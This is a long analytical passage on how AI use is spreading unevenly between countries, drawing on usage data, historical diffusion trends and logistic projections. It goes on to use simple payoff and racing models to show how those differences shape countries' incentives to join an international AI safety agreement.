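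Anthropic's two reports from early 2026 showed no sign that AI use was converging between countries. The January report did find that use was evening out between American states, fast enough that it could become equal in two to five years. That projection compared two samples, each covering about a week, from August and November 2025. A change over three months can reflect a new product or the start of a school term as easily as a lasting trend, and Anthropic's March report found that convergence between states had slowed. States also share a language, a currency and a national market, so even lasting convergence between them would be weak evidence that India and the United States will converge.

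The index is built from shares, so one country's score can rise only if other countries' scores fall. If Indians doubled their use of Claude while the rest of the world tripled its use, India's score would go down. A falling score means that a country's use is growing more slowly than the rest of the world's, though it may still be growing very fast.

### Shallow use and heavy use

In software development, the volume of AI use has grown much faster than the number of users. GitHub is a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, and a pull request is a proposal to add a change to a project. Microsoft reports that pull requests associated with AI coding agents, which carry out programming tasks largely by themselves, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. That is a 28-fold increase, while the world's AI user share rose by less than a fifth. Counting users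 would therefore miss nearly all of this growth, although the amount of useful work surely grew less than 28-fold because agents can produce many small changes.

Microsoft doesn't break these pull requests down by country. Its closest figures cover all code uploads, with or without AI, which grew by 129% in Japan and 78% worldwide over the year to early 2026. Coding agents seem likely to spread first among professional programmers at well-funded companies, given what they cost to run. If they do, the gap in the volume of AI use between rich and poor countries could widen while the gap in users stayed the same.

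Businesses in poorer countries seem to be at an early stage of using AI. World Bank surveys in 2026 found that about one in five small firms in six developing economies used chatbots, mostly for shallow tasks. This share isn't directly comparable to the 16.2% of people in the Global South who use AI, because a firm can count as a user when a single employee drafts an occasional letter with a chatbot.

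Low wages make shallow use a sensible choice for many of these firms. Leading AI companies have typically charged about $20 a month for a basic subscription. At a firm that pays its staff $40 an hour, the subscription pays for itself if it saves half an hour a month, but at a firm that pays $2 an hour, it has to save ten hours. The second firm may reasonably stick to the free version, and it has even less reason to pay for agents, which cost more. AI companies can lower their prices somewhat. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than a quarter of its standard price. But the computing power needed for each answer costs about the same wherever the customer lives, which limits how far a company can cut prices for poorer countries without losing money.

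Estimates of the labour cost that AI saves will tend to show larger gaps between countries than counts of users do, because an hour saved in a high-wage country is worth more money, even if the task and the AI are identical. These estimates are useful for predicting which economies will come to rely on AI, but they understate what AI does for a clinic in a poor country that has no doctor to replace.

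### The missing Chinese users

China is the largest gap in these measurements. Anthropic has almost no data on it, and Microsoft has to estimate usage in a market where many people use domestic chatbots on their phones. CNNIC, the Chinese state agency that publishes internet statistics, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population.

That number is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. About 4.2 billion of the world's 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64 live in Microsoft's South, which must include China to be that large. With 13.1% of them using AI, the South had about 550 million users in the first half of 2025. If both counts were right, all the other developing countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, would have had only about 35 million users between them, which isn't credible. CNNIC includes children and older people and may define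 use more loosely, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

Correcting Microsoft's figure for China could greatly narrow the gap between North and South. Suppose Microsoft put China near the Southern average of 13.1% in early 2025, and the true share was CNNIC's 36.5%. China has a little under a quarter of the South's working-age people, so the South's average would rise to about 18.5%, and more than half of the 9.8-point gap would disappear. However, Microsoft's figure for the United States is also far below the survey result, so correcting only China would understate the North's lead. The two national surveys give 54.6% for the United States and 36.5% for China, a ratio of 0.67. They cover different ages and may ask different questions, but they suggest that the two countries that build most frontier models are closer in relative terms than Microsoft's division into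 North and South implies.

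## What does the historical pattern predict for AI, and how far can it be trusted?

If AI followed the trends of the past two centuries, it would reach countries outside the West about nine years after its invention, and people there would end up using it about a fifth as intensively as Westerners do. If the trend in Microsoft's recent user counts continued, the Global South would reach the North's early-2026 user share around the middle of 2029. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the first extends trends that began with cotton spindles and the second extends four data points that cover little more than a year.

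### Extending the trend lines to 2022

For countries outside the West, the trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted to their 25 technologies are

ln(lag) = 4.37 − 0.0106 × (year of invention − 1820)

ln(intensity) = −0.60 − 0.0050 × (year of invention − 1820)

where the lag is in years and intensity is a fraction of the Western average. The natural invention date for AI is 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, since the historical series date electricity from the first commercial power station and not from the first dynamo. The number in brackets is then 202.

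ln(lag) = 4.37 − 2.14 = 2.23, which gives a lag of 9.3 years

ln(intensity) = −0.60 − 1.01 = −1.61, which gives 20% of the Western level

The Western lag line, 3.60 − 0.0076 × 202, gives a lag of 7.9 years, so the West would lead by only 1.4 years. Dating AI from 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, adds about half a year to the lag elsewhere and hardly changes the intensity.

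The internet is a good test of the lag line because it is the newest technology in the data. For an invention date of 1983, the line predicts a lag of 14 years outside the West and 10.6 years within it. Comin and Mestieri's estimates for the internet average six years across a sample that includes both groups, so the line's predicted lags are too long by a factor of about two. The line is much closer for the PC, predicting 15.6 and 11.4 years against an average estimate of 14.

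AI has also spread faster than the historical trend predicts. The trend puts its arrival in the average Western country in late 2030, but by early 2025 Microsoft counted 13.1% of working-age people in the Global South as users. A few enthusiasts might use a technology before its estimated arrival date, but an eighth of the working-age population is too many to explain that way. The nine-year lag is therefore wrong for AI, probably because AI spreads over networks and devices that had to be installed for earlier technologies.

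The intensity line is harder to dismiss. It puts countries outside the West at 24% of the Western level for the internet and 26% for PCs. The estimates for those countries average about 28% and 44% if the samples include all 17 Western countries, so the line was roughly right for the internet and too low for PCs. It is also a poor guide to any single country, because the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation. If countries scatter around the line about as widely as they do in the whole dataset, two-thirds of them would fall between 9% and 45% of the Western level.

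The 20% also depends on the gap having widened steadily. If there was instead a single drop around 1860, which fits the data less well, non-Western intensity for AI would settle at about a third of the Western level. That is the average for technologies from the telephone (1876) onwards, assuming the same number of Western estimates for each technology. A range from a fifth to a third is therefore a fairer summary of the historical record than 20%.

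Intensity is already adjusted for income, so the gap in actual use would be larger. Ignoring wages, a country with a fifth of the West's income per person and 20% of its intensity would use 4% as much AI per person. But in Anthropic's usage data, 1% more income goes with about 0.7% more use of Claude, which implies that the same country would use 32% as much. India, which is poorer than this example, uses about 7.5% as much Claude per working-age person as the United States. Early use of Claude therefore looks less unequal than the trend implies, but the data cover one company's early customers, while the trend describes where countries settle after decades.

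### Fitting S-curves to the user counts

On a logistic S-curve, the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every year:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + rt

Here p is the share of people who use AI, r is the pace, t is time in years and a sets the starting point. The table gives the user shares from Microsoft and, for the latest quarter, InfoQuest as log odds, with each figure placed at the middle of its period.

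| Period | Years since April 2025 | South, log odds | North, log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 0 | −1.89 | −1.21 |
| Second half of 2025 | 0.5 | −1.81 | −1.11 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.875 | −1.70 | −0.97 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.125 | −1.64 | −0.91 |

The best-fit straight lines through these points rise by 0.22 log odds a year in the South and 0.28 in the North. In the first quarter of 2026, the North's user share was 27.5%, a log odds of −0.97, while the South's log odds were −1.70. At its fitted pace, the South would take 3.3 years to rise by the difference of 0.73, reaching the North's early-2026 share in mid-2029.

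That date depends heavily on which data points one uses. The South's pace between the two halves of 2025 was 0.17 a year, which implies a wait of 4.3 years. Between late 2025 and early 2026 it was 0.28 a year, which implies 2.7 years. If each figure describes the end of its period instead of the middle, the best-fitting line gives 2.9 years. A reasonable rounded estimate is three and a half years, plus or minus about a year. That range does not include uncertainty about whether the curve is the right shape.

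All the points for both groups lie on the lower part of the curve, so they can't show where growth will stop. The next table therefore projects the same data under two assumptions. The first two rows assume that everybody will eventually use AI. The other two assume that use will level off at the share of people online today, 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South.

| Assumed ceiling | Group | Mid-2030 | Mid-2035 | Mid-2040 |
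|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | North | 56% | 84% | 96% |
| Everybody | South | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| People online today | North | 55% | 79% | 87% |
| People online today | South | 31% | 50% | 60% |

The two assumptions give nearly the same figures for 2030 and very different ones for 2040. Neither is realistic, since internet access will grow and some people will never want AI. The leading countries provide a little evidence about ceilings. The user share in the United Arab Emirates rose from 64.0% in late 2025 to 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 73.3% in the second, so growth has slowed but not stopped. Singapore gained only 0.9 points in the latest quarter, to 64.3%, although nearly everyone there is online. It may be close to its ceiling, or it may have had one slow quarter.

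The South's starting point is uncertain too. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. If China's official count of AI users is closer to the truth, the South's share in early 2025 was about 18.5% instead of 13.1%. At the South's pace, growing by that much takes 1.8 years, more than half of the lag between the two groups.

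Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, argued on the company's podcast Tools and Weapons that the user shares are suitable for tracking trends. But the shares are corrected for internet access, so when a country's official internet figure rises, its estimated number of AI users rises too, even if nobody's habits have changed. A projection of AI use in the South is therefore partly a projection of internet access.

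The two calculations are compatible because one concerns how much people use AI and the other how many people use it. By 2035, at least half of working-age people in the South could be asking a chatbot the occasional question while companies in the North run AI agents all day.

### Reasons to expect a more even spread

AI has spread quickly partly because people can use it on phones and networks they have often already paid for, whereas a town that wanted electricity in 1920 needed a power station and wires. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons for AI's speed, and also cites its ease of use, since people can type or speak to it without special training. By comparison, the report notes, American electrification took over 30 years to get from cities to farm households, and the PC took about 20 years to reach most American homes.

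This argument is strong for individuals asking questions but weaker for companies. Appel and colleagues also found that demanding business uses depend on giving the model the right information, which for some firms means expensive work on their records and organisation. A firm that keeps its accounts on paper is in much the same position as a factory owner in 1900 who could buy an electric motor but would have had to rebuild the factory to get much out of it.

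Users of earlier software mostly had to learn its menus, and often English, but people can address a chatbot in their own words. Models have also become much better at languages other than English. Microsoft reports that accuracy on Japanese professional examinations rose from about 51% in earlier models to over 90% in recent ones. In South Korea, the user share rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. GPT-5 was also better at most other things, so it would have attracted some of those users anyway.

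Countries also don't need their own frontier models to benefit from AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report* (2026) recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that people adapt to one task and one place, for example to help a nurse with a diagnosis or a farmer with a crop disease. These tools can work where bandwidth and computing power are scarce. They make it cheaper to start using AI, but they don't give a country the abilities of a frontier model.

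Unlike earlier technologies, AI could do part of the work of its own adoption. Economists have long found that educated workers speed up the use of new technology because they work out what to do with it, and Caselli and Coleman's results on computers fit that view. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might now play this role itself. A small manufacturer without a programmer could ask an agent to build its stock-keeping system, connect it to the bank, and explain it to the staff in Bengali. If a shortage of skilled people was the main reason some countries used new technologies less intensively in the past, capable agents would weaken the historical pattern more than anything else on this list.

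But agents also help firms in rich countries, which can afford more agents and have better records for them to work on. Agents would narrow the gap only if a lack of skills has held poor countries back more than a lack of money, electricity and other resources. Comin and Mestieri didn't set out to explain why the gap in intensity widened, so we can't tell from their work how much of it agents would remove.

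Forecasters of advanced AI disagree about the same question, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls the "diffusion crux". The paper separates when AI can do something from when the economy has put it to use. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that the question about full automation involves economic deployment as well as ability.

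The 69 years between these dates are hard to defend as a purely technical delay, because a machine that is better than people at every task is also better at installing machines and training staff to use them. Respondents may have been thinking of laws, costs and mistrust, which would slow adoption however capable the machines were. Or they may not have compared their two answers, since changes of wording alone can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years. The survey also predates several generations of models. It shows that researchers expected a long delay between ability and use, but it is weak evidence of its length.

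### Reasons to expect a less even spread

Many places lack the devices and networks that make AI easy to adopt. About 11% of people in the countries Microsoft classes as the Global South have no electricity, compared with 2% in the North. According to the World Bank's October 2026 post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, about 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline. The region has 18% of the world's population and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity. The lack of data centres matters less than the lack of internet connections, because an African company can rent computing power abroad. But renting leaves the company dependent on foreign suppliers and often with slower service.

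Firms in better-connected countries also lag. About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and the World Bank reports a wider gap for advanced applications. It attributes the lag to unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy. This fits the historical pattern, which predicts a ratio of about a half for any use and a lower one for advanced use. The Indian figure excludes unregistered businesses, where most Indians work and which probably use AI less.

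Language remains a barrier for speakers of all but a fairly small group of languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them, using archived copies of the site from each December between 2020 and 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. The number of models falls much faster after roughly the 116th-ranked language, and nearly all the languages ranked higher have official status somewhere.

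The number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. The researchers link European languages' advantage to public support for minority languages, which suggests that governments can improve a language's position by spending money on it.

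A model on Hugging Face may be useless, and a language with few dedicated models may still work tolerably in ChatGPT. To check the first problem, Occhini and colleagues looked at the languages researchers use in tests and found a similar concentration. The second is harder to settle with their data. The multilingual test Microsoft relies on covers only 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but also French, German and Chinese. Better models have helped speakers of Japanese and Korean, and perhaps speakers of the next hundred languages. There is little evidence either way for most of the other 6,000.

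Occhini and colleagues also argue that language AI does not follow the usual S-curve. They estimated how many people had at least one ready-to-use conversational model in their language each year from 2020 to 2024, and fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose two halves can differ in shape. Assuming the curve's usual form, with time in years, their estimates imply that coverage was 40% of its eventual level at the start, 78% a year later and 93% after two years. Phones, PCs and electric cars all spread more slowly at first.

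The comparison is uneven because the researchers measured phones and cars by what people bought, but AI by what was available. A developer who lists 200 languages for one model immediately adds all their speakers to the total, whether or not any of them uses it. Population coverage of 4G networks overstates use in poorer countries in the same way. The result is good evidence that the adoption lag for AI is short, but it doesn't show how intensively people use it.

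Agents are likely to widen the gap in volume because the computing power they use costs about the same in Lagos as in London. Appel and colleagues found that price has little influence on which tasks businesses give to Claude through its programming interface, and that businesses often choose the more expensive tasks. This doesn't show that cost is a minor obstacle, because their sample contains only businesses that had already decided to pay and leaves out any in poorer countries that the price deterred.

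Some people also can't get the best models at any price. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. A developer can also keep a model for its own staff, or sell it only to selected customers, for fear that others would use it for cyberattacks. Britain similarly banned exports of textile machinery until 1843, while the mechanical spindle, the oldest technology Comin and Mestieri studied, was spreading. British machine-makers smuggled many machines out, and foreigners could copy them. But a model that runs only on its developer's computers is much harder to smuggle.

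In Comin and Mestieri's model, the adoption lag is the age of the best version of a technology in use in a country. For an ordinary machine, that age depends mostly on what buyers can afford and install. For AI, it also depends on what the developer is willing to release. An AI model that a company keeps entirely to itself at first creates inequality between companies, since a shopkeeper in Ohio can't use it any more than one in Kenya can. It creates inequality between countries if it helps the company's research and products pull further ahead, or if the company's government gets access and others don't. Neither Microsoft's user share nor Anthropic's index would show the difference, because both count a person with an old free model like any other user.

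### A century's progress in a decade

The World Bank's *World Development Report* argues that AI could allow poorer countries to achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, the most optimistic claim about them by a major institution. This can't be a claim about income. A country whose income per person grows by 1% a year becomes 2.7 times as rich in a century, and would have to grow by more than 10% a year to do that in a decade. A country growing by 2% a year, the rate of long-run growth in Comin and Mestieri's model, would have to grow by 22% a year instead. South Asia, the fastest-growing region, is growing by 6.8% a year.

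The claim makes more sense for particular services. A country with few doctors needs generations to train enough of them, but a nurse with a good diagnostic tool could do part of their work much sooner. The report's examples are of this kind: medical care, education, courts and advice to farmers.

Its estimates for jobs support the hope that the potential gains are fairly even. AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and 18.7% in high-income countries. The risk of automation is much less even, at 4.5% of jobs in developing economies and 14.2% in high-income countries. But these figures describe what AI could do if people used it. If firms in poorer countries used AI in only a fifth of the jobs where it would help, as the intensity trend might suggest, the 16.2% would fall to about 3%.

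The World Bank makes its claim about the coming decade conditional on governments quickly closing the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. Historically these gaps have closed slowly. The Bank's programme aims to bring electricity to 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. Roughly 570 million there had none in 2023, so even if the programme fully succeeds and the population doesn't grow, well over 200 million will still lack power. Nearly a third of rural schools in the region lack reliable electricity.

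If the conditions fail, the World Bank expects AI to widen the gaps between countries. Appel and colleagues similarly worry that poorer countries, which have been catching up in recent decades, could start to fall behind again if the countries that use AI most also gain most from each use. The optimistic claim is therefore plausible for services that need only a phone and a modest connection, in countries that already have both. It is much less plausible for the countries furthest behind, which would have to build the foundations and see the benefits within the same ten years.

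### What would favour each projection

The projection from user counts is easier to check. It puts the South at about 22% at the start of 2028. Even the slowest pace so far would put it at 20%, so a lower figure would mean that growth had stalled, most likely because the interested people who are online had already signed up. If user shares in some countries kept rising past today's level of internet access, that would be evidence against a low ceiling.

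For the gap to narrow, the South's log odds would have to rise faster than the North's for several quarters in a row, which hasn't happened yet. Some countries are already moving faster. Thailand's user share rose from 12.4% to 13.4% in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of about 0.36 a year in log odds against the South's 0.24, though a single quarter of rounded figures is weak evidence. The same pace in Nigeria or Pakistan would be stronger evidence that the gap could narrow, since many people there lack an internet connection or speak a language that models handle badly.

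The historical projection would gain support if the share of users converged across countries but the volume of use didn't, as with PCs and the internet. For example, the share of Indian firms that use AI might rise from half the American figure to four-fifths, while their use of agents stayed at a tenth of the American level. If instead small firms in poorer countries went from no software at all to agents that run their accounts and orders, that would be the best evidence that AI can do the work needed to adopt it. To tell which is happening, researchers would need figures for the volume of use by country from several AI companies, including Chinese ones, and some record of which models people were using.

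## How does uneven uptake change what countries gain or lose from a safety agreement?

A safety agreement would lower the risk of disaster for every country, but countries that use AI heavily would lose more from slowing it down than countries that use it lightly. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could divide governments.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost every country ten years' income, and an agreement lowers its probability by half a percentage point. The expected benefit is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, or 5% of a year's income. Suppose also that the agreement slows AI enough to cost 10% of a year's income in a country that uses AI to the full, and proportionately less elsewhere. If u is intensity of use, with full use as 100%, then as a share of a year's income

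net gain = 5% − 10% × u

| Intensity of use | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 5% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 70% | 5% | 7% | −2% |

The country with an AI use intensity of 27% gains by joining the agreement, and the one at 70% loses. These figures are close to the early-2026 shares of people using AI in the Global North and the United Arab Emirates, though user share is only a rough stand-in for depth of use.

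Light users do better than heavy users whichever numbers one picks, but whether any country gains depends on how much the agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe. If it lowered the probability by one percentage point, the benefit would be 10% and no country would lose. If it lowered it by a quarter of a point, the benefit would be 2.5% and even the country at 27% would lose slightly. Nobody can measure this probability, so two governments with identical economies could estimate it differently and disagree about signing.

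Some catastrophes would also hit heavy users harder. A country that runs its hospitals and power grid on AI has more to fear from a cyberattack on those systems than one that keeps paper records. If a catastrophe would cost the country at 70% uptake fifteen years of income instead of ten, its benefit would rise to 7.5%, and it would gain by joining after all.

### Catching up, rank and free riding

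Light users gain less from an agreement if it also slows the growth of their AI use. The country at 27% may expect to double its use of AI within a few years. If losing that growth costs it another 3% of a year's income, its total cost is 5.7% and it is better off without the agreement.

Some commitments would slow a country's catching up more than others. A cap on training leaves today's models available, so a firm that has barely started using them loses little if the next model arrives late. A ban on publishing model weights would hurt that firm sooner if it relies on models it can download for free.

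Governments also care about their rank. America leads at the frontier and China has made diffusion a priority, and Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* argues that neither will sign anything that freezes the other's advantage. On that view, China would object to a cap on training that preserved the American lead, and America would object to a deal that slowed its developers while China went on spreading AI through its factories. A country with 27% uptake could also worry about staying there, even if it would gain more than it lost by joining.

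Most countries can't build a frontier model, so whether they sign doesn't change the risk. If the United States and China kept an agreement between them, the country with 27% uptake would get the 5% benefit whether or not it signed. If signing also required it to limit its own use of AI, it would gain only 2.3% by signing, so it would do better as a free rider.

A cap on training is different because a model that nobody trains is unavailable everywhere. The country at 27% loses 2.7% whether or not it signs, so it gains nothing by free riding. The country at 70% loses 2% either way and can't prevent the agreement, unless it offers its data centres to developers seeking to escape the cap. Free riding is therefore a bigger problem for rules on use, testing and reporting than for a cap on training, as long as the states that could train above the cap have signed.

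### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Builders of frontier models can't rely on others to hold back for them. Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental treaties, where one country's restraint also benefits all the others. Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* compares such cases to the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Within a country, a court can solve the problem by enforcing a contract, but no court can do this reliably between countries, which may also refuse to sign a treaty or give notice and leave. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to stay in, given what the others would do if it left.

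A simplified version of the theory shows how restrictive this is. Suppose ten countries can each hold back at a cost of 2% of a year's income, and each one that does so gives all ten a benefit of 0.5%. If all ten hold back, each gains 5% − 2% = 3%. But a country that leaves saves 2% and loses only 0.5%, provided that the others carry on. They will carry on as long as they still gain from it, which takes at least five members, since four would get a benefit of 2% and just break even. So members leave one by one until five remain. The treaty is then stable with half of the countries in it, because if one of the five left, the other four would give up and the leaver would lose its 0.5% gain.

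If the benefit of each country's restraint doubles to 1%, full cooperation would give each country 8%, far more than before. But three members are then enough to make the treaty worthwhile, so the other seven can safely stay out. Barrett also concludes from fuller models that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

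Repeated dealings help countries cooperate, but mostly when few countries are involved. In theory, patient countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain any mutually beneficial deal by threatening to retaliate against cheats. But after one country cheats, the others may do better to renegotiate and forgive it than to carry out a punishment that also hurts them, and the cheat knows this. Barrett shows that the possibility of renegotiation can prevent full cooperation among three or more countries, though not between two.

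States usually comply with the treaties they sign, but this is weaker evidence that treaties change behavior than it seems, because states may sign only what they would have done anyway. Barrett also notes that free riding can persist even when every country joins a treaty, if they all promise too little. He thinks the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked because its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The threat was credible because production would otherwise have moved to those countries. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change focused on targets and gave little thought to enforcing them.

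Every country's emissions add to total pollution, but much of the danger from frontier AI may come from the most advanced model anywhere. If so, holding back achieves nothing unless every state able to build such a model does the same. This removes the reward for cheating on partners that hold back, because cheating brings back the whole danger. If holding back costs 4% of a year's income and brings the 5% benefit only when everyone complies, a country will comply if it expects the others to, and race if it doesn't. Barrett calls this a coordination game, and cooperation in it depends more on trust than on punishment.

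An agreement is harder to trust when more states are able to break it. If each state has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 81% for two states (0.9²) but only 35% for ten (0.9¹⁰). It is 48% for seven, the number of countries that had a model in Microsoft's 2025 top 200. For ten states to reach 81%, each would need about a 98% chance of complying.

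A country that intends to comply needs to estimate only whether its partners will. Suppose each partner has a 90% chance of complying, and the agreement brings a 5% benefit only if everyone complies. With one partner, the country's expected benefit is 4.5%, which is more than the 4% cost. With nine partners, the chance that they all comply is 39%, so the expected benefit falls to 1.9% and the country should refuse. Breaches probably aren't independent, because a discovery that tempts one country tempts the others too. The chance that all ten countries comply is therefore higher than the 35% that independence would imply, but the number of countries still matters a great deal. An agreement on frontier models has a better chance of working while only a few countries can build them, and signatures from countries that can't build them add almost nothing to its security.

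### How close the race is

The gap between competitors matters as well as their number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

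Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. Anything higher tempts the runner-up to reduce its own safety and win. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

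If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The model lets teams trade safety for speed without limit and gives the whole prize to one winner, so these figures aren't forecasts. Still, they show why the spread of frontier model development matters more here than the spread of chatbot use, since only the former adds teams and narrows the lead.

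In this model, an agreement that slowed only the United States would shrink its short lead over China and make the race more dangerous. An American official could use the model to argue for widening the lead, for example by denying China chips, but that would probably also increase enmity. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

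Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, enmity of 1 and the same spread of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. That is awkward for safety agreements, which usually require countries to reveal what they are doing.

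Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms continually adjust how fast they develop AI, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, they keep pace with safety research. In between, either outcome is stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before release, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

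The models give different results because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. When rivals can respond, openness lets them reward each other's restraint. AI development so far is more like the model in which rivals can respond, because it has been a long series of releases that competitors watch closely. Fudenberg and Koh studied firms, but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

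Openness has drawbacks even when rivals can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this in a model where stopping is permanent. If a firm takes too long to discover that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. Somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. Very fast detection makes stopping stable again. A modest improvement in monitoring between countries that half trust each other might therefore achieve nothing.

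### Inventing AI or spreading it

Armstrong and colleagues assume that whoever builds the technology first gets the prize. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that in the past, economic leadership instead passed to the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, which were not always the countries that invented it. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews, describes his main cases. Germany had outstanding chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and more widely in the American economy.

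Ding attributes the difference largely to skills. A country needs a few brilliant inventors, but also many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a brewery or a railway. He concluded that the United States was better placed than China to train such engineers for AI, even though China did well on measures of innovation such as patents and scientific papers.

If Ding is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier is worth little, and a cap on training takes little power from the leader as long as its firms can keep spreading their existing models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly observes that leads on benchmarks change hands monthly and confer no lasting advantage. A government that believed this should accept limits on training more readily than limits on use, while one that expected the race to have a single winner would fight hardest over limits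 on training. On Ding's argument, heavy use of AI is also a source of national power, so countries that use it heavily would have more to lose from limits on use than the 10% in the payoff model suggests.

One reviewer, Daniel Drezner, points out that the theory explains past transitions but gives no way to tell in advance which technology will be general-purpose. The delays it describes also last decades, which is too long for most politicians to plan around. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether relying on foreign platforms could make a country benefit less than the technology's spread through its economy would suggest.

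Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it might drive its own spread, which is the most important objection for a safety agreement. In Ding's historical cases, the country that invented a technology was not the one that trained the engineers to spread it. If a frontier model can do the engineers' work, the country that has it first could also spread it first, and a short lead would be worth much more. A government that expects this would have a stronger reason to race and would find little reassurance in Ding's cases.

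### What people want, and whom their governments depend on

Opinion surveys don't support the payoff model's prediction that people in countries that use little AI should be the keenest to slow it down. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* surveyed adults in 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea.

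The market-research firm Ipsos (2026) found high excitement about AI in several Asian countries, including China (83%), India (79%), Thailand (77%) and South Korea (74%). Yet South Korea's user share is about three times Thailand's. The United States also has a much higher user share than Thailand, but Americans are among the most worried people in Pew's survey. Enthusiasm in Thailand and India fits a hope of catching up better than the idea that light users have little to lose.

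People who are excited about AI can still support safety rules. In India 63% of people were also nervous about AI, and in Thailand 61% were. In China, 79% said they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. Opinions in poorer countries may also change as people learn more. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. If learning about AI makes people more excited, support for limits could fall as AI spreads. But people who are already excited may also seek out more news about AI, and one survey can't separate the two effects.

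None of these questions covered a cap on training or the chance of a catastrophe, and someone who worries about a chatbot doing a child's homework counts as concerned in Pew's data. The surveys are more informative about whom people trust to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to do so effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. An agreement run by the United States and China alone, which Barrett's theory favours because it involves only two parties, would put the two less trusted of these three powers in charge.

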